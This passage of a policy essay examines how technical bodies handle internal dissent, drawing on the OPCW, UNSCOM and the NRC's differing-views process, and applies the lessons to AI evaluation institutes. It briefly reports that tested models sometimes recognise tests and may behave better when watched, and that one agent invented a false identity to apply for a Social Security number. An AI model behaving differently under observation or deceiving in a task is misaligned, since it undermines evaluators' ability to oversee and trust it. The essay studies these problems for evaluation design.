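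This is weak evidence for Bentsen's claim that dissent can increase support. Only one of his six main comparisons was statistically significant, and the 4-point gap between the split and unanimous versions of the asylum ruling could easily be due to chance. A safer conclusion is that the split did no visible harm.

People's prior opinion of the court made a clearer difference. Among those who opposed the asylum ruling, acceptance was almost 50% higher for people with the highest regard for the court than for those with the lowest. This puts AI evaluation bodies at a disadvantage, because most have had less than three years to earn such regard.

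Salamone also found that newspapers were more likely to cover a Supreme Court ruling if the judges had disagreed, even after he allowed for how newsworthy the case was. Rulings with narrower majorities attracted more critical coverage. A body that publishes an objection should therefore expect journalists to lead with it.

### Dissent that comes out later

None of these experiments tests whether hiding dissent does more harm than publishing it. A proper test would need at least three groups. One would read a unanimous report, another the same report with a published objection, and a third would read the apparently unanimous report and later learn that its publisher had left out the objection.

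The closest result comes from an experiment by Batteux and colleagues, described in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*. They gave some people an uncertain message about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked and others a more confident one. The uncertain message did not necessarily reduce trust at first. When participants then saw evidence that the vaccines worked less well than stated, their trust in a government representative generally fell, but it fell less among those who had received the uncertain message.

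This somewhat supports the rival view, since a body that reports an objection early has less to retract if the objector is right. But nobody in the experiment had concealed a disagreement. Deliberate concealment would probably anger people more than overconfidence, although that is a guess. It is also unclear what would happen if the hidden objection were wrong, as Henderson's probably was.

Another limitation of the experiments is that the participants were members of the public. A foreign ministry has its own scientists, allies and interests, and may read a dissenting opinion mainly to see whether it can use it. Most of the studies that Dries, Schneider and colleagues pooled also used invented situations, so the organisation behind the message was not real and had no past record or enemies.

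### How governments respond to split rulings

In *The dilemma of dissent*, published in The Loop, the political scientists Daniel Naurin and Øyvind Stiansen summarise their finding that states were less likely to comply with decisions of both the Inter-American Court of Human Rights and the European Court of Human Rights if a judge had dissented. For the Inter-American Court, they examined 1,272 orders to 21 states and estimated a 56% chance of full compliance with a unanimous order and a 24% chance with a split one.

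The gap is large, but it may exaggerate the effect of dissent. The judges split on only 80 of the orders, which came from 11 judgments against six states. The researchers counted ten cases with dissents, and in eight of them the dissenter was a temporary judge, whom the accused state may appoint for its own case. A state that appoints a sympathetic judge may already intend to resist. The researchers adjusted for such appointments and for other early signs of resistance, but calculated that a fairly modest unmeasured factor could make the result statistically insignificant.

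Judges who expect defiance sometimes work harder to agree, which may also bias the figures in the other direction. Salamone cites Earl Warren, the US chief justice who negotiated a unanimous ruling against school segregation in 1954 because he feared a divided court would encourage resistance. If judges often do this, many of the hardest cases end up among the unanimous ones, and dissent could do more damage than the figures suggest.

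These cases are still the best evidence on how governments behave, and the mechanism is plausible. A government that loses a case can quote the judge who agreed with it, and a developer whose model fails a safety test could likewise quote a dissenting tester. The comparison is imperfect because the courts order states to do things, while the UN panel and AISI have no such power. But governments can ignore their findings, and a published dissent gives them a respectable reason to do so.

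### Three kinds of damage

A technical body can lose credibility in at least three ways. People may stop believing one of its findings, members may withhold access, data or money, or the governments that created the body may take away its mandate. One of these can happen without the others, as it did to both the OPCW and an earlier weapons inspectorate in Iraq.

On 21 April 2021, almost two years after Henderson's paper appeared online, the OPCW's members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote and hold office in the organisation. They had never done this to a state before. The proposal needed two-thirds of the votes cast for or against, and it received 85%. The June 2018 vote that let the OPCW assign blame, held before the leak, had passed by 82 to 24. The comparison is rough because the proposals were different, but it gives no sign that opposition had grown.

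The 2021 vote to suspend Syria shows that most of the members who took a side were still willing to act on the OPCW's work, despite a long public campaign against it. The vote is poor evidence of what governments believed about Douma. It followed OPCW findings about attacks in two other Syrian towns, Ltamenah and Saraqib, so a government could have doubted the Douma report and still voted for suspension. Alliances also influence such votes.

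The OPCW also kept its mandate after the leak. Syria refused to admit the team that later investigated Douma, but probably not because of the leak, since it had already opposed giving the OPCW the power to assign blame. The leak most clearly damaged belief in the Douma finding. Russia and Syria had rejected that finding before Henderson's paper became public, but the leak gave them a better argument.

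### UNSCOM and Scott Ritter

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) fared much worse. The Security Council created it in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer, led its investigations into how Iraq hid these weapons. He resigned on 26 August 1998 and accused the Security Council and the US government of failing to support the inspections. His complaint was about policy, unlike Whelan's and Henderson's objections, which concerned what the evidence showed.

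Further damaging disclosures followed. Ritter spoke publicly about the help UNSCOM had received from Israeli intelligence. In January 1999, the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* reported that the United States had used the commission to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. In March, the *Post* reported that American agents had also hidden listening equipment in UNSCOM's monitoring system without telling the commission. In December 1999, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC).

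The dates do not support the conclusion that a public quarrel destroyed UNSCOM. Iraq suspended cooperation with the inspections on 5 August 1998, three weeks before Ritter resigned, so his resignation did not cause the original loss of access. The inspectors left in mid-December, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq. Newspapers published the spying reports the following month, so those reports did not drive the inspectors out.

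The reports made it much harder for UNSCOM to return to Iraq. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and now it had evidence. Russia and UNSCOM's other critics on the Security Council had a stronger case for replacing it. When the Council created a new body, UNMOVIC, it responded to the problem by requiring inspectors to be UN employees, whereas UNSCOM had borrowed most of its experts from governments.

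Governments went on using UNSCOM's work after it had lost Iraq's cooperation and then its mandate. UNMOVIC took over its archives and its list of unanswered questions, and the US government cited UNSCOM's figures for missing Iraqi weapons when making the case for war in 2003. The OPCW, by contrast, kept its mandate and the support of most members while a single finding remained in dispute.

The UNSCOM case does support the idea that concealment is dangerous, but the United States had concealed spying, and publishing minority opinions would not have helped. The equivalent for an AI institute would be a tester who secretly passed details of a company's model to an intelligence agency or a rival developer. Companies would then have good reason to shut the institute out, even if its reports were accurate. An open argument about whether testers gave a model enough attempts at a task gives companies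 a much weaker reason to do so.

### The disputes nobody hears about

The Douma and UNSCOM disputes are well known because they went badly wrong. When an inspectorate settles a disagreement privately and the objector is satisfied, historians usually have no record of it, which makes internal disputes look more dangerous than they are. But there is also no public record when managers silence an objector who never goes to the press, which makes suppression look riskier than it is. Nobody knows how many cases of either kind are missing, so a few famous scandals cannot show which policy works better on average.

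The court studies avoid part of this problem because courts publish dissents in ordinary cases as well as notorious ones, but the studies still miss judges who disagreed and kept quiet. AI evaluation bodies are new enough to collect better evidence from the start. Each body could publish a yearly count of the differing views its staff raised, showing how many changed a finding, how many were rejected and how many later appeared in the press. The counts would have to include withdrawn objections, since some staff may have changed their minds and others may have given up.

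## Before testing: settling who may dissent and on what evidence

An evaluation body that wants to count its staff's differing views must decide whose views qualify, what question a test should answer, which score would matter and who can see the evidence. It should make these choices before anyone runs the model, because once the scores are in, everyone knows which result each choice favours. A manager who then rules that a critic was never on the team will seem to be hiding bad news, even if she is right.

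Researchers in many fields preregister their studies, meaning they commit to a plan before they collect data. NAAIMES, the international network of testing institutes, calls this best practice for AI too in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the guidance completed in July. The guidance recommends that evaluators review and approve their experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they start setting up the model. But it does not cover how to interpret results, which is where many disputes begin.

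### Why competent testers disagree

The network's members have published three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a pilot described in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the second, which checked two models' safeguards in ten languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the third, which tested AI agents on fraud, leaks of personal information and cybersecurity. The members mainly wanted to compare methods, so they are open about what went wrong. The models they used are well behind today's best, and the scores matter less than how easily they changed.

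Elicitation changed some of them a lot and others hardly at all. In the cybersecurity tests, each attempt had a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), and doubling it produced almost no extra successes. But AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that evaluators need large budgets to see what recent models can do. Models completed one simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, only when AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, about 8% of the institute's cyber tasks required budgets above 10 million tokens. A tester in the joint exercise who thought 2.5 million was enough was right about those models but would be wrong to assume the same of newer ones.

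Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, also affects scores. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average score on a set of hacking puzzles by about 39%, while the other model was much less sensitive. Seah and colleagues name Model E as the sensitive one in their detailed analysis but Model F in their key findings. A colleague who had worked on the temperature tests could have caught that slip if they had seen the final draft and had somewhere to send a correction.

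Some failures are the testers' fault. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files or broken connections, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The instructions for one task gave the file name as "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed as a result. One tester might exclude those attempts because the instructions were wrong, while another might keep them because a more capable model would have found the right file. Both choices are reasonable, but they produce different scores.

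Testers often use a second model to score answers because human scorers are slow and expensive. In the second exercise, the judge model disagreed with human scorers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. It often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. Agents were harder to score in the third exercise, where one judge model disagreed with people on 15 to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23 to 41%. When an agent started a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, human scorers failed it because it had started the task, while some judge models passed it because it had not finished. A more accurate judge model would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what counts as failure.

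Human scorers also disagreed with each other about the same run. They had to decide, for instance, whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. In the second exercise, some scorers changed their labels when they reread an answer.

If a model's training text includes the test questions, a problem known as contamination, a high score may reflect memory more than skill. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute suggests keeping a large proportion of test items secret and comparing scores on the secret and public ones. A much higher score on the public items points to contamination. But the secret items may also be harder, so testers can still disagree about how far to discount the result.

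Models can also notice that they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that this had become more common. In the third joint exercise, agents seemed to realise it in at least two of one model's English runs and five of the other's, out of 156 tasks each. One agent invented a false identity, used it to apply for a US Social Security number, and added that people should use such simulations responsibly. A strict tester would record a failure, while a more lenient one might say that the agent went ahead only because it thought the application was not real. Test awareness can also make a model look safer than it is, if it behaves well because it suspects that it is being watched. Transcripts cannot rule this out, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

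Even an accurate score may be a poor measure of harm. One model scored eight percentage points higher in Farsi than in English on protecting sensitive information. The Canadian testers who analysed the results doubted that it was really safer. They thought it was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, and expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out that people usually use AI through applications, so a test of the model alone can miss risks that appear only in the finished product. It can also miss safeguards that the product adds.

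### What to write down before the first run

A body cannot prevent all these disagreements, but it can settle some of them while nobody knows which side will benefit.

"Can this model break into a simulated company network without human help, using these tools?" is much easier to answer than "Is this model dangerous?", which leaves every result open to argument. According to the French advice that AISI summarises, evaluators should first establish which decision the test will inform, for whom, and what results would change the next step. A narrow question may miss a danger nobody thought of, so testers should be free to report surprises separately. The question should also specify place and date where they matter. In the second joint exercise, Canadian testers found that a copyright prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not work under Canadian law, because the poem's copyright there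 had expired in 2016.

A fixed elicitation budget makes results comparable, but it can hide what a model can do. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI keeps a 2.5-million-token limit in one series of tests for comparability, though AISI acknowledges that the limit reduces success. Even with that limit, two recent models succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks, which left AISI with very wide margins of error at the top of the scale.

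An institute that can afford it should test models with both a fixed computing budget and a generous one, and base safety decisions on the generous one. It also needs a stopping rule, such as doubling the budget until the success rate rises by less than two percentage points. Gains may never fall that low. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on simulated attacks and found that performance rose by roughly the same amount each time computing power was multiplied by the same factor, with no plateau. If the money runs out before the rule applies, the institute should describe its score as a minimum.

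Testers often improve their prompts and tools during testing. If they do this on the same tasks they later report, the improvements may work only on those tasks. NAAIMES describes this as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests setting aside a handful of items for exploration, then using about 70 to 80% for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final score, with no overlap. It also wants testers to record the settings they tried and dropped, so that a colleague can check whether the team chose the most convenient result. Splitting the data this way makes the final test smaller, which widens the margin of error.

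A capability threshold is incomplete until the body also says how sure it must be that a model is above or below the threshold. This decision rule should specify the statistical method, the number of attempts, how to treat faulty runs and who settles disputed scores.

### An invented example: 18 or 27 successes out of 50

Suppose an institute is testing whether a model can carry out a certain type of cyberattack. If the model's success rate is above 50%, the developer must add safeguards before release. Two teams each draw 50 tasks at random from the same large pool, and the model tries each task once. It succeeds 18 times (36%) for Team A and 27 times (54%) for Team B, which has better tools.

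The scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold, but 50 attempts leave a lot to chance. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates that fit a score reasonably well. The Wilson interval is a standard version for percentages. If r is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96, its two ends are:

(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

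This gives about 24 to 50% for Team A and 40 to 67% for Team B. To compare the teams, the institute divides the gap between them by its standard error, using their combined success rate of 45%:

z = (0.54 − 0.36) ÷ √(0.45 × 0.55 × (1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 1.8

The p-value is about 0.07, meaning that if the tools made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. That misses the usual 5% standard, but it does not show that the tools had no effect. Each team would need about 120 attempts to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size.

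The institute's verdict depends on its decision rule:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 18 of 50 (36%) | 27 of 50 (54%) |
| 95% Wilson interval | 24–50% | 40–67% |
| Require safeguards only with proof that the model is above 50% | No safeguards | No safeguards |
| Require safeguards unless there is proof that it is below 50% | No safeguards, barely | Safeguards |

The first rule requires the whole interval to lie above 50%, which takes at least 32 successes. Neither team has close to that many, so they can disagree about the model and still agree about what to do. The second rule requires the whole interval to lie below 50%, which takes 18 successes or fewer. Under this rule, the model is cleared on Team A's result but not on Team B's. With 19 to 31 successes, the interval includes 50%, so neither requirement is met.

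A small change could also reverse Team A's result. One more success would have raised its upper limit from 49.9% to 51.8%. The more cautious Clopper–Pearson method puts the limit slightly above 50% even with 18 successes, so whether the model needs safeguards could depend on the choice of formula. If a judge model had scored the attempts and disagreed with people on 15% of them, the lowest disagreement rate in the third joint exercise, seven or eight of the 50 scores would be in doubt.

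Each rule makes one kind of error more likely. With 50 attempts, a model with a true success rate of 60% would go without safeguards about two times in three under the first rule. Under the second, a model with a true success rate of 40% would require safeguards just as often. More attempts reduce both errors, but someone still has to decide which is worse. For a capability that could help people kill on a large scale, unnecessary safeguards are the less serious mistake. Companies have sometimes taken this view. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened protections on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models might help someone make biological weapons.

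The institute cannot tell from the statistics which team ran the better test. Team B's result counts for more in judging what a well-equipped attacker could do, provided the team did not tune its tools on the tasks it reported. Team A's may be more relevant to an attacker with ordinary tools. Combining the scores into 45 out of 100 would not show what either kind of attacker could do.

The calculations also assume that the attempts are independent. Institutes often run the same task several times, and treating every run as a new task makes simple intervals too narrow. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) favour explicit statistical models that also estimate how difficult each item is.

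### Who may object, and what they may see

The people who run a model are not always the best placed to notice a mistake. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined what each member of the network did in the three joint exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks and scored answers in Kiswahili, while Canada translated, scored and analysed answers in Farsi and Cantonese. There is no record of either country running a model, though Adan and colleagues could not tell whether they had wanted to.

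This division of labour matters because the judge models in the third exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan scorers could see errors in Kiswahili that the lead institutes might miss, but they worked with scoring tools designed elsewhere. A rule that let only the people who ran the model file a differing view would exclude these scorers.

The right to object should depend on the work someone has done. Before testing, the body should circulate an internal team list with each person's name, task, access and dates. Everyone on it should be able to file a differing view, including translators, scorers, engineers and outside experts hired for the test. In a joint exercise, the list should include staff from every participating institute. People who leave should keep the right for a fixed period after the results are published, perhaps six months. When someone joins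 late or helps informally, a named manager should add them to the list that week.

The developer and government officials should be able to point out factual errors, but they do not work for the body and should not file differing views. Letting them file such views would give the company under test, or a ministry that dislikes the result, the same standing as the body's own experts.

Broad rules will produce more objections, some of them poor, and may slow publication. The body can limit this burden by asking each objector to identify a particular number or sentence and explain what is wrong with it. It should not restrict who may object by seniority, since a junior scorer may have read more transcripts than anyone else.

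Access is a harder choice. The more people see the evidence, the more likely someone is to find a mistake. But wide access also makes it more likely that test questions will reach a developer and become useless, or that instructions for an attack will reach someone who wants to use them. Companies may share less if they think their secrets will circulate. The Canadian institute would give different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to developers. An evaluation body needs similar levels for its own staff:

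- Everyone on the team list should see the plan, the scoring rules, the settings tried and dropped, the scores and the draft report.
- People who score or analyse results should also see the transcripts they need.
- Only named people should see dangerous test items, methods for defeating safeguards and company secrets.

Someone who needs more evidence to support an objection should be able to ask for it and get a written answer within, say, five working days. The body could let her read the material under supervision, or ask a colleague who already has access to check a specific claim for her. Using a colleague protects secrets better, but she then has to rely on that colleague's judgement. If the body refuses both, it should not later dismiss her objection because she had not seen everything, a criticism the OPCW made of Henderson.

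Embedded assessors depend on the company for access, so they should settle before they arrive whether the whole team will see the same material, and write any differences into the agreement. Otherwise one assessor may write a finding that the others cannot check.

Synthesis panels can make most of the same choices before they start drafting. They can agree on the question, the cutoff date for new evidence, what would justify calling a conclusion well supported, and which members will see each draft.

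### Keeping a disagreement log

During the work, the team should keep a short log of disagreements that could change a score, a verdict or the confidence expressed in the report. Each entry needs the claim, the evidence the person has seen, what would change her mind, and the outcome. The teams in the invented example might have written these:

| Claim | Evidence seen | What would change the person's mind | Outcome |
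|---|---|---|---|
| Team B tuned its tools on the tasks it reported | Record of settings, but not the task list | At least 25 successes on 50 new tasks | Team B got 26; objection withdrawn |
| Team A's token budget was too small | Transcripts of 20 failures that hit the limit | Similar results when the model retries those tasks with the old budget and with four times as much | 2 successes with the old budget, 9 with the larger one; draft now gives both |
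| Success on a simulated network says little about real companies | Task descriptions and scores | A test on a network with active defenders | No time to run it; unresolved |

The column on evidence shows whether two people disagree about the same evidence or have seen different evidence. If they have seen different evidence, the easiest solution may be to show them both everything. The column on what would change each person's mind often points to an experiment that would settle the matter in an afternoon. It also makes it harder for either side to keep demanding more evidence after an unwelcome result.

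Some people will be unable to name any evidence that would change their minds. They may be stubborn, or they may disagree about how much risk is acceptable, which no test can settle. In the second case, the evaluation body should record the disagreement in the log and refer the question to whoever set the threshold.

The second joint exercise offers a modest precedent, as human scorers wrote down why they disagreed with the judge model. For the third, the organisers moved the judge models' scores off the main scoring sheet so that the scores would not influence people. Testers should likewise record their own view of an important result before reading their colleagues' entries.

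Someone outside the testing team should keep the log. Each entry should have a date, and corrections should be added as notes that leave the original intact. A withdrawn objection should stay in the log with the reason it was withdrawn.

This takes time, and staff may be less candid if they think their words could end up in a newspaper or a court case. Keeping entries short and technical reduces that risk, and so does storing dangerous details in a secure file and putting only its reference number in the entry. Any entry still unresolved when the draft is finished should go to a formal review.

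## Running a formal review of a differing view

In a formal review, someone who did not write the finding examines the objection, and someone with authority answers it in writing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has run such reviews for decades. It has also audited them several times, so the weaknesses of its review process are better known than most.

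At the NRC, an employee who disagrees with a draft can file a non-concurrence, and one who disagrees with a position the agency has already adopted can file a differing professional opinion. An employee whose non-concurrence fails can still file a differing professional opinion once the document is issued.

### Objecting to a draft

The NRC (2006) introduced non-concurrence across the agency as an interim policy. Under the directive it later adopted (NRC, 2020), employees can file a non-concurrence on a document if they wrote it, contributed to it, reviewed it or have to sign off on it. Other employees can ask a manager for permission to file, but contractors cannot file.

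The objector must normally talk to her supervisor first. If that fails, she fills in the first part of a form with her reasons, the likely effect on the agency's work and what she would do instead. A programme manager checks that she is eligible. Her supervisor adds comments, and a coordinator summarises the issues. The objector can correct the summary before anyone evaluates the issues, which helps prevent the common problem of managers responding to an objection she didn't make.

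If she wants a written answer, the coordinator drafts one, and the form then goes back to everyone who has to approve the document. Colleagues who have already approved the document can change their minds. At the OPCW, the few people who saw the final Douma report before publication had no comparable chance to read Henderson's paper alongside it.

The senior manager one level above the official signing the document normally approves the answer. The objector has no say in who approves it. This is quick because the manager already knows the subject, but he may also have set the deadline or wanted the conclusion. An objector who distrusts her managers gets little from this route except a record.

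That record still has some effect. The official normally cannot sign until the evaluation is complete, and must consult the director of the Office of Enforcement, which runs both routes, before making an exception. The evaluation has no fixed time limit, and managers may not blame the objector for a delay. If she leaves the agency, the review continues using her form. No such rule protected Whelan's questions about the symptoms at Douma when his contract ended.

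An employee can also just take her name off a document. Her supervisor must then tell the signer why, but nobody has to evaluate her objection. Managers may not remove her name to stop her from filing a differing view.

### Objecting to an adopted position

The second route is slower and more independent. Under the NRC (2023) directive, employees and contractors can file, but contractors cannot appeal. Commissioners, certain political and policy staff, and lawyers representing the agency in the same dispute cannot file. The agency does not accept anonymous filings, but a manager can file on behalf of someone who wants to keep their name from the reviewers.

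The filer identifies the position she disputes, explains what could happen if the agency keeps it, and rates the issue as high, medium or low for urgency, safety and complexity. She also lists the expertise a reviewer would need and can name people she would like on the panel.

The programme manager screens the filing with the director of the Office of Enforcement. They reject matters still in draft, personnel grievances, and issues the agency has already reviewed unless there is significant new information about them. Allegations of misconduct go to the Inspector General. The programme manager may then bring the filer and the decision-maker together to look for a quick settlement. If they agree and the filer withdraws the filing, the case ends.

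Otherwise, the agency appoints a panel, normally of three people. If the filer has provided a list of names, one member should come from it. The chair must be a senior executive or adviser, normally from outside the office handling the case, and can never be the filer's supervisor or her supervisor's supervisor. As far as possible, nobody on the panel should have helped to form the disputed position. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with the filer and may call in outside experts. It should not consider her qualifications or motives. That rule would have spared the OPCW much of its argument over whether Henderson had belonged to the mission.

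The panel only advises. The head of the office that produced the disputed document, or a deputy, normally decides the case and can reject the panel's conclusions, but must explain the decision in writing. This is the weakest part of the design because, after 75 working days of independent review, the case returns to the person with the most to lose by admitting an error.

The 2023 targets add up as follows:

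| Stage | Target in working days |
|---|---|
| Screening | 10 |
| Attempt at a quick settlement | 10 |
| Appointing the panel | 10 |
| Panel's review and report | 75 |
| Decision | 30 |
| **Total before any appeal** | **135** |
| Time to file an appeal | 15 |
| Decision on the appeal | 77 |

An appeal goes to the executive director for operations, the agency's top career manager, or to the commissioners if the office reports directly to them. It must focus on technical flaws in the decision, and the ruling is final. If every step took the maximum time allowed, a case would last more than ten months. If the filing seems to point to an immediate danger to the public, the programme manager tells the agency's leaders, who can act without waiting for the panel. When the case closes, the filer can ask for the file to be made public, but management decides whether to release it.

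The NRC lets staff prepare their filings during working hours and forbids managers to mark them down for it in performance reviews. An employee who suffers retaliation can complain to the Inspector General, use a grievance procedure or go to an independent federal office that handles such cases. She must still carry out work based on the decision she opposed, and managers can still discipline her for unrelated reasons, though it is usually hard to decide whether the reasons are unrelated.

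### Michael Peck and the faults at Diablo Canyon

Michael Peck took an objection through both routes. He had been the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the Californian coast. In 2008, scientists discovered the Shoreline fault less than a kilometre offshore. The plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, sent the NRC a report on the fault in January 2011. The company estimated that the Shoreline and two other local faults could shake the plant with peak accelerations of roughly 0.6 to 0.7 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity.

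The disagreement was about which standard to compare these figures with. The plant's original design assumed earthquake shaking of at most 0.4 g. During construction, geologists found a larger fault, the Hosgri, a few kilometres offshore. The NRC licensed the plant after a separate analysis showed that it could withstand 0.75 g from that fault. The new estimates were acceptable by the 0.75 g standard but well above the original 0.4 g.

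Peck thought the NRC was using the wrong standard. He saw the Hosgri analysis as an exception for a single fault that relied on less demanding engineering assumptions. He believed the licence required the company to show that vital equipment could survive the newly estimated shaking under the original, stricter methods. He said the company had not done this, and he wanted the reactors shut down until it did or the NRC amended the licence. He did not claim that the plant would fail in an earthquake.

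Peck filed a non-concurrence on an inspection report in January 2012. That October, the NRC told the company to treat the Shoreline fault as a lesser case covered by the Hosgri analysis. Peck filed a differing professional opinion in July 2013; by then he was teaching at the agency's training centre in Tennessee. A three-member panel reviewed the opinion and disagreed with him. In May 2014, Eric Leeds, head of the NRC's reactor regulation office, accepted the panel's conclusions, and Peck appealed.

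The appeal was still open on 25 August 2014, when the Associated Press published a story based on his confidential filing. A magnitude 6.0 earthquake had struck Napa, also in California, the day before. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group that wanted the plant closed, used the filing in a petition to the NRC. In September, Mark Satorius, the NRC's executive director for operations, rejected the appeal, and the agency released the case file.

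The panel concluded that the NRC had accepted the Hosgri analysis as part of the basis for licensing the plant, that the new estimates fell within it, and that there was no immediate safety problem. This is a good answer on whether the reactors were in urgent danger, but a less satisfying one on whether the licence allowed the company to use the easier method. Comparing 0.7 g with 0.75 g does not settle the licence question, because a plant can pass under one set of assumptions about how its equipment bends and absorbs energy and fail under another. Peck's objection was partly about engineering and partly about what a licence means, and the second part needed a legal ruling more than a panel of engineers.

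The procedure had two clear faults. It took almost 14 months, during which the reactors kept running, and the head of an office whose position Peck was challenging made the first decision. The review did not prevent the filing from leaking, but because the NRC had already done the work, it could publish a reasoned reply by its own experts within about three weeks. The OPCW took 44 months to give a full technical answer to Henderson.

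### Whether staff use the system, and whether it works

In Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), Mike King, the executive director for operations, says that staff use the two routes about ten times a year or less, while the agency makes thousands of decisions. The numbers used to be somewhat higher, but the scale on an NRC poster charting non-concurrences from 2007 to 2019 stops at 25 a year. An AI institute with a few hundred staff need not expect many cases.

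A low number of filings could mean that colleagues settle most disputes informally, or that they are afraid to file. In the NRC's internal review of both routes, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, Harrison (2018) concluded that the number can rise or fall for good or bad reasons and is not a measure of success.

Harrison interviewed managers and staff, as well as outsiders ranging from Duke Energy to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the nuclear industry. He collected more than 400 concerns from these interviews and from earlier audits and surveys, and sorted them into 24 categories. The categories included trust, the independence of reviewers, the quality of reviews and the effort spent on minor issues. People who had filed objections raised very different concerns from others involved in the process.

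The NRC's tracking data confirmed the complaints about delay. The data could not be used to check the other complaints, because the agency had recorded how long cases took but not whether the reviewers were independent or their answers were any good. An AI body could easily repeat this mistake. A month after each decision, it should ask the filer whether the reviewer understood her objection and whether she would file again, and someone outside management should collect the responses.

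Harrison distinguished staff who may not file because they doubt they will get a sound decision from those who expect to suffer for filing. A better panel might persuade the first group to file, but the second needs to see that earlier filers still get good assignments and promotions. The NRC studied reprisal in 2018 and revised both directives partly in response, so it evidently thought the fear had some basis. Surveys of people who have filed cannot measure how many others kept quiet.

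It is also hard to say how often objectors win. King did not tell Nuclear News how many cases had changed a decision. The managers Harrison interviewed said they would keep both routes even if no case ever changed a decision, because staff should have a formal way to be heard. That is a respectable reason to keep the routes open, but it does not show that they improve the agency's decisions.

### The March 2026 revision

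The NRC revised the system in March 2026 to make it much faster. Congress had told the agency to keep the effect of differing opinions on its schedules in proportion to their importance for safety, and President Trump had ordered a broader overhaul of the NRC. As Nuclear News reports, the new targets are a fraction of the old times:

| | Before | Target from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-concurrence | 59 working days in practice | 11–15 working days |
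| Differing professional opinion | Target of 135 working days, sometimes missed | 11–21 working days |

Three changes are supposed to make this possible. A screening tool ranks each objection by safety significance, and the agency puts more effort into those that rank higher. Staff check whether the NRC has already dealt with the issue. Reviewers now work on the case full-time instead of fitting it around their normal jobs.

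King defends the changes by saying that many of the disputes were minor. "We don't want to spend years resolving an issue if it's not that important," he said. He says the changes will not make the reviews less thorough. Before the revision, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) had also called for faster reviews and for effort that matched each issue's safety significance.

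The evidence for that is thin. The NRC tried the new process on only two non-concurrences, which took an average of 7.5 working days. Neither was a differing professional opinion, for which the agency is making the largest cut. The pilots measured speed, which can come from efficiency or from a superficial review.

The screening tool is the riskiest change. An objector often thinks her managers have underestimated a danger. If the agency uses their assumptions to rank her objection, it will probably rank it too low and review it too lightly. Having reviewers work full-time on a case avoids this risk and may save as much time.

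Public criticism has focused more on the wider overhaul than on the new deadlines. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (2026), a summary of a private discussion, lists the removal of a commissioner and senior staff, many departures, and an official telling the NRC to "rubber-stamp" decisions. In E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence*, Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists calls the overhaul an experiment to test Silicon Valley's theory that overregulation has held nuclear power back.

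In September 2026, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, the senior Democrats on the congressional subcommittees that fund the NRC, sent the agency a letter requesting every non-concurrence and differing opinion about the overhaul, along with management's replies (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). Their request shows why records of dissent are useful to outsiders and why staff may hesitate to create them. An engineer's narrow technical objection may become evidence in a dispute between Congress and the president.

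Staff who have watched senior colleagues lose their jobs may not trust even a well-drafted rule against reprisal. AI institutes that belong to government departments have the same weakness.

### How other agencies handle dissent

Harrison compared the NRC's system with several others, including one at the part of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that evaluates drugs. There, the main contact for differing opinions is an ombudsman, a neutral official who helps settle complaints. A decision-maker who goes against a recommendation must write a memo explaining why. The FDA's staff survey results improved after the agency made differing opinions much more visible. This counts against the idea that staff always prefer to keep these disputes quiet, though it does not prove that visibility caused the improvement.

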